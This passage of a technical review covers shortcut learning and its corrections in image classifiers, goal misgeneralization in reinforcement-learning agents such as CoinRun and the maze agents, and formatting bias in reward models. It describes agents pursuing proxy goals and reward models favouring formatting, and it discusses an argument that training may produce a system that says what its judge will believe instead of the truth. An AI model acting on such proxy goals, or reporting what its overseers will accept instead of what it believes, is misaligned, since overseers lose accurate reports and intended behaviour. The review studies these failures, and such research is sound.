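Both probabilities refer to the worst group in the test set, and each group has equal influence on the reweighted model's training. K is high if removing the incentive to use the shortcut makes the model much better on that worst group. In the numerical example, K is 1.536 − 0.325 = 1.21 per test example. Bell and colleagues measured 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 1.00 for CivilComments, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++.

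A valid benchmark should rank methods roughly as other benchmarks with a similar K do. Waterbirds and CelebA passed this test reasonably well, but MultiNLI failed. This weakens the case for Group DRO, whose lead in the 2022 comparison depends on MultiNLI.

Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to estimate K for their own data and pick a method that does well on the most similar benchmark. Even then, the best choice may be unstable. In their own runs, DFR came first on CelebA, Group DRO on CivilComments, and LISA on Waterbirds. LISA trains on blends of pairs of examples.

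### When minority examples are scarce

Medical datasets may have far fewer minority examples than Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender therefore compared corrections on small datasets with a very strong spurious correlation, which was as strong in the validation data as in the training data. They trained a ResNet-18 from random starting weights on each of five tasks:

- In Squares, an artificial dataset, the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the spurious feature.
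- In CelebA Smiling, the spurious feature is how opaque a watermark is.
- In CelebA Blond, it is gender.
- In Camelyon17, the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue samples, and the spurious feature is a color cast that depends on the hospital.
- In Follicles, the task is to tell whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow, and the spurious feature is its size.

The study used the Follicles dataset unchanged, with about 1,500 images. It built two versions of each of the other datasets, with 800 training and 200 validation images per version. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of the images of each class. In the asymmetric version, the feature was split evenly in one class and 98 to 2 in the other. Every minority group in both versions had eight training images and two validation images.

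All the corrections started from the same biased network. DFR fine-tuned the last layer on a balanced subset of the training images, with eight per group. Group DRO trained the whole network further. Two methods used a direction v that represents the spurious feature. P-ClArC projects this direction out of the activations and fine-tunes the layers after it. RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with the added penalty

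λ × (∇f · v)²

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. In the numerical example, this is λ times the squared weight on s.

Both methods estimate v from images of a single class, which avoids a problem with the simpler estimates used in linear erasure. Among examples with y = +1, c averages 0.8 regardless of s, so the difference between the averages for different values of s points exactly along s.

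The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new training images:

1. For each image, an image generator makes small changes until the classifier changes its answer. Delzer and Bender made four such images from every training and validation image.
2. A teacher judges whether the true class has changed as well. If the generator only made the watermark bolder, for example, a face that wasn't smiling still isn't.
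3. Images whose true class has not changed join the dataset with their original label.
4. The last layer is fine-tuned on the enlarged dataset.

The table gives average accuracy over the four groups, followed by worst-group accuracy, both in percent. DFR, Group DRO and the two direction methods had the true group labels.

| | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
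| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
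| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
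| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine tests. Delzer and Bender attribute this to the new images it generates, which enlarge the minority groups. For example, only eight training images show an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, and CFKD can generate many more.

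CFKD and DFR both fine-tuned only the last layer, but on symmetric Squares CFKD reached 94.5% and DFR reached 52.1%. CFKD's result shows that the last layer's inputs were good enough, so the difference must come mostly from the data. Delzer and Bender instead suggest that DFR struggled because earlier layers separate such simple features better than the last one.

DFR normally uses held-out examples, but here it reused training images because held-out examples would have given it an advantage over the other methods. The networks already classified most of those training images perfectly, which left almost no loss to learn from. Group DRO faced a similar problem because it started from a network that had already fitted its training data. DFR had more to learn from on Follicles, where the network's accuracy on the balanced subset of 93 images per group was only 81.6%, and it raised average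 group accuracy by ten points.

CFKD also had help that the other methods lacked, from a teacher network that was trained on balanced data and stood in for a human expert. For most datasets, the teacher judged about 4,000 generated images. This would be more work for a person than labelling the 1,000 original images by group, though the person would not have to know the spurious feature in advance. Bender led the development of CFKD, so this is not an independent test of it. The method failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, and the researchers could not work out why.

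### Why choosing a model became unreliable

Delzer and Bender chose the settings of every method except CFKD by average group accuracy on the validation set. With two validation images in a minority group, a single image changes that average by 12.5 points. A corrected model that is right on only 30% of a minority group still has a 9% chance of classifying both images correctly. If a researcher tries 20 settings that all produce such models, and their results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one model classifies both correctly.

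Choosing settings by validation accuracy most hurt the methods with the most settings. For P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest when the projection came after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it came after the sixth. DFR and Group DRO were less affected because they had few settings to choose from. CFKD avoided the problem by measuring how often the teacher agreed that the true class had changed.

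Differences of 20 points between methods on a single dataset in the table may be chance. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with group labels inferred by SpRAy, a tool that clusters maps of the image regions a classifier relies on. On symmetric Squares, the inferred labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy rose from 53.6% with the true labels to 75.2% with the inferred ones.

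SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and the researchers had to pick out the clusters by eye. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, only 20% of the images SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there. RR-ClArC with inferred labels did worse on Follicles than the uncorrected network.

### Several shortcuts at once

Each of these datasets has one designated shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The model must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The shortcuts are the background and an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each matches the type of car in 95% of training images.

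The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls below the model's average for the training mix of groups when one or both cues are misleading.

| Method and labelled shortcuts | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| DFR, both | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| Group DRO, background only | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
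| DFR, background only | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Group DRO, object only | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| DFR, object only | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

When the researchers labelled only one shortcut, both methods reduced the errors it caused but increased the errors caused by the other shortcut. Group DRO produced both the larger reduction and the larger increase. Li and colleagues conclude that mitigating one shortcut makes models rely more on the other.

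The numerical example suggests a second explanation. Suppose there is another shortcut t, which is also right 95% of the time and is independent of c and s given y. Standard training now gives the score 2.197c + 2.944s + 2.944t. When only t is misleading, s cancels it out and c decides, so accuracy is 90%. DFR with groups based on s alone removes s and leaves 2.197c + 2.944t. Accuracy in those cases then falls to zero because t outweighs c, although the weight on t has not changed. A correction can thus do harm just by removing a cue that compensated for another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) derives an exact condition for when removing a shortcut hurts a particular group.

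Methods that infer the groups also reduced errors from one shortcut while increasing errors from another. After one epoch of standard training, the network's predictions matched the background in 83% of validation images and the object in 61%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. When JTT used the first model's mistakes after one epoch, it reduced errors from the background and increased errors from the object. When it used the mistakes after two epochs, the opposite happened.

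Li and colleagues also found an unexpected shortcut in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese, and adding a similar watermark to all test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures, which should reduce reliance on texture, made the network slightly more likely to recognise cartons by the watermark.

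Last layer ensemble, a method proposed in the same paper, trains several last layers on one feature extractor, each on images in which a different cue has been altered. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the three drops shrank to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no labels for individual images, but its users must know every shortcut and have a way to alter it.

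Unknown shortcuts remain a problem even for methods that need few labels. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) criticizes researchers for often evaluating these methods as if the validation set identified every group that matters.

### Labels, costs and known failures

Comparisons often sort methods by the group labels they require, but the usual categories are coarse. For example, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) puts JTT and DFR in the same category because both need group labels only for the validation set, although only DFR trains on those labels.

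The methods differ more clearly in how much computation they need. After storing the features of 1.2 million stylized ImageNet images, Kirichenko and colleagues could run DFR on them in minutes on a single graphics processor. Group DRO has to retrain the whole network for each setting. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, DFR took a few epochs and Group DRO several hundred or more, though never over two hours on such small datasets. P-ClArC took one or two minutes per setting, and CFKD needed the most computation.

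DFR is the natural first choice when the shortcut is known and there are a reasonable number of held-out minority examples, since it does about as well as Group DRO for much less work. If there are only a handful of such examples, getting more probably matters more than which of these methods is used.

| Method | What it changes | Information needed | Cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
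| DFR | Last layer | Group labels for held-out data | Minutes, once features are stored | Missing core feature; very few or reused minority examples |
| AFR | Last layer | Class labels; a few group labels for tuning | About 6% more than standard training | Mistakes that do not identify the minority group |
| NeuronTune | Selected neurons and last layer | Class labels; held-out examples that contradict the shortcut | Repeated scoring and refitting | Neurons that mix core and spurious features |
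| LEACE, P-ClArC | A direction in the activations | Labels for the spurious feature | Low, apart from the search for the best layer | Wrongly estimated direction |
| SHIFT | Sparse autoencoder features | A person's judgement of each feature | A trained autoencoder and manual inspection | Shortcut with no recognisable feature |
| CFKD | Training data and last layer | A teacher's judgement of generated images | High; needs an image generator | Poor generated images, which are hard to diagnose |
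| IRM | Whole network | Environments in which the correlation differs | Full training for each setting | Too few environments; no reliable way to set the penalty |
| JTT | Whole network | Class labels; group labels for tuning | Two rounds of training for each setting | Several shortcuts; tuning without group labels |
| Group subsampling | Whole network | Group labels for training and validation data | Less than standard training, because it uses less data | Loss of useful data |
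| Group DRO | Whole network | Group labels for training and validation data | Full training for each setting | Overfitting of small groups; unlabelled shortcuts |

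## Is goal misgeneralization the same failure, and do the same corrections work on agents?

Researchers have tested nearly all the corrections above on classifiers. Unlike a classifier, an agent chooses a series of actions, and reinforcement learning trains it by rewarding actions that lead to good results. Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, resembles a learned shortcut. The coin game mentioned earlier is the best-known example.

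### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left, must get past obstacles and enemies, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. A program generates widely varied levels but always places the coin at the far right. Running to the right therefore earns the same reward as collecting the coin in every level, including unfamiliar ones.

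Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels like these and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They ran into some coins on the way, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. The agents missed the real coin less often than this calculation implied, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

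The researchers then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training images contradict the shortcut, but networks still learn it. The number of exceptions may explain part of the difference. If the CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels, as the same group's maze agents did, then 2% is 2,000 levels. Waterbirds has only 240 exceptions, few enough for a network to memorize.

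Adding a little variety to training helped less in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

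Shah and colleagues (not the group that studied simplicity bias) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent's score barely changed when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident. When they trained the agent with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level, it learned to find the coin everywhere.

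### Two definitions

An agent that fails in new conditions may have the wrong goal or may just be unable to cope. Langosco and colleagues separate these cases by comparing two explanations of the path τ that it takes. In the first, it pursues some reward function R. The probability of the path, averaged over the candidates for R, is

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)

where η(R) is the prior probability of R. In the second, it is a "device" that follows fixed rules without aiming at anything, and a similar average gives p_device(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward in the new environment is low and p_agent(τ) is on average higher than p_device(τ).

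The researchers checked this in a small grid world. A path straight to the goal's old position was millions of times more probable for an agent than for a device. A policy that had memorized one route, and got stuck when it started somewhere else, looked more like a device. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so the CoinRun result is based on observing the agents' behavior.

Shah and colleagues use a wider definition that covers any learning system, whether or not it represents a goal internally. They call a model capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended goal in new conditions but acts in line with a different one. Shortcuts in classifiers can also count, as with the X-ray classifier whose misgeneralized goal was to detect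 the hospital.

The capability requirement resembles the premise behind last-layer retraining, that the network already computes the features the intended rule needs. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that books flights by weighting cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. The weights (−1, −5, −3) and (1, −5, 2) explain a user's past choices equally well, but the second set favors expensive night flights. Changing the weights is enough to correct this, but no weights would make the assistant choose the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for that. Tuning a neural network to pursue the intended goal might require changing many layers, so an agent can meet the definition of goal misgeneralization even if last-layer retraining can't correct it.

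### How agents differ from classifiers

Unlike a classifier, an agent affects the inputs it receives next. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent is rewarded for chopping down trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward, so its experience fit both the goal of chopping sustainably and the goal of chopping as fast as possible. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. The agent's own competence, rather than any outside change to the environment, created the conditions in which the two goals differ, and examples collected earlier would not have included those conditions.

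An agent can also create the spurious correlation itself, which *Bad Habits* (2023) calls policy confounding. Suppose a signal at the start of a maze shows which way to turn at the end, and the agent has learned to take a different path for each signal. Its position then reveals the signal, so at the end it can choose its turn by position alone. If a patch of ice forces it onto the other path, it turns the wrong way. The correlation exists only under the agent's habits, so a researcher who looked only at the maze would not find it.

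The link between features and outputs is also less direct in agents than in classifiers. The shape of a beak is evidence for one label, but the right move toward a coin depends on where the coin is and what lies in between. Many agents also have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward, and the two can learn different proxy goals. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and its estimate peaked at the wall there. When Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases, so correcting the critic alone might not correct the actor.

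Nobody has listed the groups either. Waterbirds was built around a chosen spurious feature, but an agent's proxy could involve anything that stayed the same throughout training. Even in CoinRun, researchers needed the experiment with the passable wall to show that the actor was moving right and not seeking the wall. Shah and colleagues point out that training conditions always have many fixed features, such as the absence of a pandemic, and that researchers often fail to include the relevant variety even for image classifiers.

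Making an agent more capable can make this failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a separate model of reward. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the world helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order, often by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that chose a bad order, the agent skillfully followed it and scored far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its own negative rewards.

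None of this shows how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, although the agent that followed the bot came from an unrelated project.

### Editing a maze-solving network

The most direct test of a post-hoc correction on an agent uses one of the maze agents from Langosco and colleagues. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, more often when the cheese was close. Three distances, including the one from the cheese to the corner, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent therefore seems to have several goals whose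 influence depends on the situation.

The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. To test whether these channels affect behavior, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

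Setting a single activation in one channel to a high value often made the agent head for the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. Mini and colleagues measured this by taking the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route to the target, then averaging over all possible targets. The average was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. These averages describe individual steps, not how often the agent reached the target. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow a ten-step route without a detour 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695.

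Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find. The edits also worked less well for targets far from the path to the top right corner, so the old proxy goal still affected where the agent went.

Redirecting an agent to a chosen square is different from correcting its goal. For that, the agent has to care more about the cheese or less about the corner. Mini and colleagues tried something close to this with two vectors:

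- The cheese vector is the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.
- The top-right vector is the difference between the activations for a maze whose open squares extend further towards the top right corner and those for the original maze. Adding it made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely.

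The edits could thus strengthen the wrong goal and weaken the right one, but not the reverse. One possible reason is that the agent already sees the cheese, so a stronger signal of its position gives the later layers no new information. The experiment supports the premise that an agent with the wrong goal can still represent what the right goal requires, but it also shows that finding this representation is not enough to make the agent act on it.

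### Refitting only the last layer

A search found no study that refits only an agent's last layer on disambiguating levels. Researchers could test this on the CoinRun agents by freezing an agent trained with the coin always at the end, running it on levels with the coin in random places, and fitting a new last layer to the actions of an agent that does collect coins. They could first check whether the coin's position can be decoded from the last layer's inputs. The maze results do not settle this, because the cheese-tracking channels are only halfway through the network, and later layers may discard the information.

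One round of refitting might also not be enough. The corrected agent would visit places the original never reached, so its new last layer might receive inputs missing from the data used to fit it. This problem does not arise with a fixed set of bird photographs. Researchers could collect new data from the corrected agent and refit again.

### Training against the worst levels

Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors, as IRM does, might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. They did not test this, and it could not work on the original CoinRun levels, where the coin's position never varies. Any method that relies on reward needs some levels where the goals conflict. If these levels are rare, ordinary training may give them too little weight.

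Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this into two theorems. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall short of the best possible return by more than some amount C. (The return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, and they scale it to lie between 0 and 1.)

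The first theorem concerns standard training, which maximizes average return. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels, and training ends within ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. For example, if α is 1%, ignoring the true goal in all the distinguishing levels lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that is accurate only to within 0.01 can't rule out such an agent. If distinguishing levels make up a share β of the levels after training, the agent's average return after training falls short by more than βC.

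The second theorem concerns regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own. Minimax regret training minimizes the average regret on whichever mix of levels makes it highest. An agent that ignores the true goal can no longer keep its average regret low through the easy levels, because an adversary can choose a mix made up only of levels where ignoring that goal lowers the return. An agent that plays every level perfectly has no regret on any mix, so the lowest achievable worst-case average is zero. Any agent whose worst-case average is within ε of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on every mix, including the one it meets after training.

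Group DRO also optimizes for the worst case, but it needs group labels, whereas here the adversary finds the difficult levels. Regret is a better objective for the adversary than raw return, because an adversary that minimized return could pick levels where no agent can score well, and those would teach the agent little about the true goal.

The guarantee still depends on disambiguating data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that disambiguating levels are available for the adversary to use in training and that the reward in those levels is correct.

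Their experiments used three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, as in an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the mouse collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening the chests. The training levels have many more chests than keys, so collecting every key is a good strategy. In the distinguishing levels, keys outnumber chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

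Standard training failed in the first and third worlds until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, but in the second, 1% was enough. The effect of 2% in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. The standard method kept generating new levels, so it is unlikely to have failed because it memorized exceptions.

The researchers compared it with two methods that search for high-regret levels. Prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random changes to the stored levels. With cheese in the corner, both methods learned the right goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some versions did so with fewer.

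ACCEL did best when the researchers calculated regret exactly by solving each level with a graph algorithm. With exact regret, it resisted goal misgeneralization in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. In a realistic task, however, the best possible return is unknown, so the practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in a level. In the world with keys and chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return in the distinguishing levels, so the estimated regret was too low and ACCEL did worse than standard training.

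Replay can't find distinguishing levels if the original mix contains none. ACCEL could still prevent the failure, but only if its random changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the designers have to allow that kind of change even if they don't know which levels matter.

### Asking a person which goal is right

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, took a different approach, called concept extrapolation. It uses new levels without any rewards and a single choice by a person. The steps were:

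1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the end, and record which images went with a reward.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, without giving it any reward.
3. Compare the new images with the old ones and produce two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end.
4. Show a person an image that scores highly under each candidate and ask which one is right.
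5. Train the agent on the new kind of level, using the chosen function as its reward.

The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 test levels:

| Agent | Coins collected |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Concept extrapolation, maximizing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Concept extrapolation, with a person's choice | 71.70% |

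Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a fourfold improvement over the standard agent because they count only coins above the 55.50% that an agent gets by always moving right. Their agent's overall coin rate was 12.6 percentage points higher than the standard agent's, and it still missed 28% of the coins. In one case, it turned back for a coin while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. The percentages are not directly comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

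The comparison is uneven because the new agent trained for 100,000 steps on the same kind of level as in the test, while the standard agent never saw such levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders can't examine the important step of generating the candidates, and two of the five authors belong to Aligned AI, the company that built it. That step looks easy in CoinRun because two candidates were enough and a person could tell them apart at a glance.

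### Learning one goal after another

One remedy for an agent that has learned the wrong goal is to train it further on the right one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what remains of the first goal after further training. They trained agents to reach an object of a given color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each agent to reach a second object. In total, they had 108 agents with one or two stages of training. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

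The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. After the second stage, the agents still favored features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. If the two goals did share a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

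Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Let φ list an object's features, with a one for each feature it has and a zero for the rest, and let w be the value that the agent gives to each feature. The object's value is then φ·w, and training raises it to a target T. Leaving out a matrix that lets some features count for more than others, the update is

w_new = w + φ × (T − φ·w) / |φ|²

Suppose an agent starts with all values at zero and trains on a red cross. Red and cross each end up with a value of T/2. It then trains on a red diamond, which is already worth T/2 because it is red. Red and diamond each gain half of the missing T/2, so red rises to 3T/4 and diamond to T/4, while cross stays at T/2. The agent now values a red cross at 1.25T and the red diamond at T, so it would still prefer its old goal. Nothing in the second stage corrects this, because the agent never has to choose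 between the two.

This suggests that further training should include situations in which the old and new goals conflict. The full model was fitted to 298 agents, some of them trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives the researchers tried. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, so their order had a real but small effect. The study used toy mazes, one network design and one random seed per agent.

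Its results also show how hard it is to predict which feature an agent will favor. Shape usually mattered more than color, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests that an apparent preference for shape in that test comes from an arbitrary choice of color channel. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that detects the yellow line by its red component would also respond to a red line, while one that uses the green component would not. Which channel an agent uses may depend on the random seed.

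### The argument from ambiguity

These experiments leave open whether better training could guarantee the right goal without data that separate it from the proxy. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that it cannot if training judges agents only by how well they perform. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let U be the intended goal and V another goal. Suppose that in every training condition, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
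2. Suppose there is also some condition outside training in which every policy that is optimal for V does very badly by U.
3. Consider an agent that pursues V optimally in all conditions. By the first assumption, it is also optimal for U throughout training.
4. If the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce this one.

CoinRun with the coin always at the end comes close to this situation. The theorem shows only that training may produce the wrong agent, not that it will or how likely this is. The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers a related case in which the goals differ in training, but too rarely to matter.

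Friedl and colleagues mainly want to train a system to report honestly what it believes, including about things that people can't check. If the person who judges the answers is always right during training, telling the truth and saying what the judge will believe earn the same reward. The two strategies differ only on questions that the judge gets wrong. The problem is worse if the judge already makes predictable mistakes in training, because every optimal agent then learns to say what the judge will believe.

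The argument fails if any one of its assumptions is false, so there are three ways to avoid its conclusion. One is to add conditions in which the goals conflict and reward the right goal. Placing coins at random and using minimax regret both do this, but the approach requires a correct reward in exactly those conditions, and nobody can supply one for questions that no judge can answer.

Developers can also use information other than the agent's performance. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods as future work. SHIFT does something similar by having a person judge a classifier's internal features. In concept extrapolation, the extra information is a person's choice between two reward functions.

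The third option is to use a training method biased toward the intended goal over others that fit the training data equally well. Shah and colleagues recommend research on these biases for this reason. The biases are currently hard to predict, and in CoinRun they favored an agent that runs to the right.

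## Do the corrections work on language models and reward models?

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, so these models can learn proxy goals too. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that scores responses and is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. If the better answers in those pairs also tend to be neatly formatted, formatting becomes a spurious feature. A language model trained on the reward model's scores may improve its formatting instead of its answers. Since a reward model turns a text into a single number, much as a classifier does, researchers can try similar corrections on it.

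### Editing out a preference for formatting

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. They tested the edited models on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct response with an incorrect one and measures how often a model scores the correct one higher. Guessing would score 50%. The correct response is better formatted than the incorrect one in the Easy pairs, formatted the same in the Normal pairs, and worse formatted in the Hard pairs. The Hard pairs therefore correspond to the minority groups in Waterbirds.

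SteerRM relies on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that other researchers had already trained on Llama-3.1-8B, so it needs no training of its own:

1. A language model writes an answer in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text, and then strips out the markup without changing the words. Sun and colleagues used 500 such pairs.
2. The reward model processes both versions. For each SAE feature j, the method computes the mean and the variance, over all pairs, of the difference in activity between the Markdown version and the plain one.
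3. It rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 and ranks the features by mean / (variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature ranks high if it responds to Markdown strongly and consistently.
4. Whenever the reward model scores a response, the method sets the top ten features to zero and passes on the activations that the SAEs reconstruct from the rest.

The ten features came from about 1.3 million across the first ten layers. Most of the highest-ranked ones were in layers 1 to 3. One responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

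In the numerical example, the estimated direction pointed partly along c. The pairs avoid this problem because the two versions contain the same words and so can't differ in correctness. The method needs no labels for which answers are correct, but someone has to know that formatting is the problem.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models. The last row shows the accuracy of a simpler edit that subtracts the average difference between the Markdown and plain activations.

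| | Easy | Normal | Hard | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | 69.5% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 69.9% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% | 51.5% |

SteerRM raised accuracy by 7.3 points on Hard pairs, where formatting misleads, and lowered it by 5.1 points on Easy pairs, where formatting helps, as removing a shortcut should. But much of the shortcut remained. The gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points, and the edited models did only slightly better than guessing on Hard pairs. Some of the remaining gap may come from other cues, such as length, that differed only slightly between the paired responses.

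Removing more features might help. On one model, the three accuracies moved closer together as the number removed rose from five to 50, and overall accuracy peaked at about 72.1% with 30. The number of pairs also matters. On the same model, the gain on Hard pairs was 1.4 points with 100 pairs and 9.2 with 500, though Sun and colleagues consider 100 enough for comparable performance.

The method also worked on a reward model based on Gemma, where accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 39.1% to 44.8%. To test a different cue, politeness, the researchers added phrases such as "glad to help" to the incorrect responses in 200 pairs. This lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%, which is only ten more correct answers.

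### Are sparse autoencoders necessary?

Subtracting the average difference reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues conclude that debiasing requires SAEs because the network's representations of formatting and quality are too entangled for a simpler edit.

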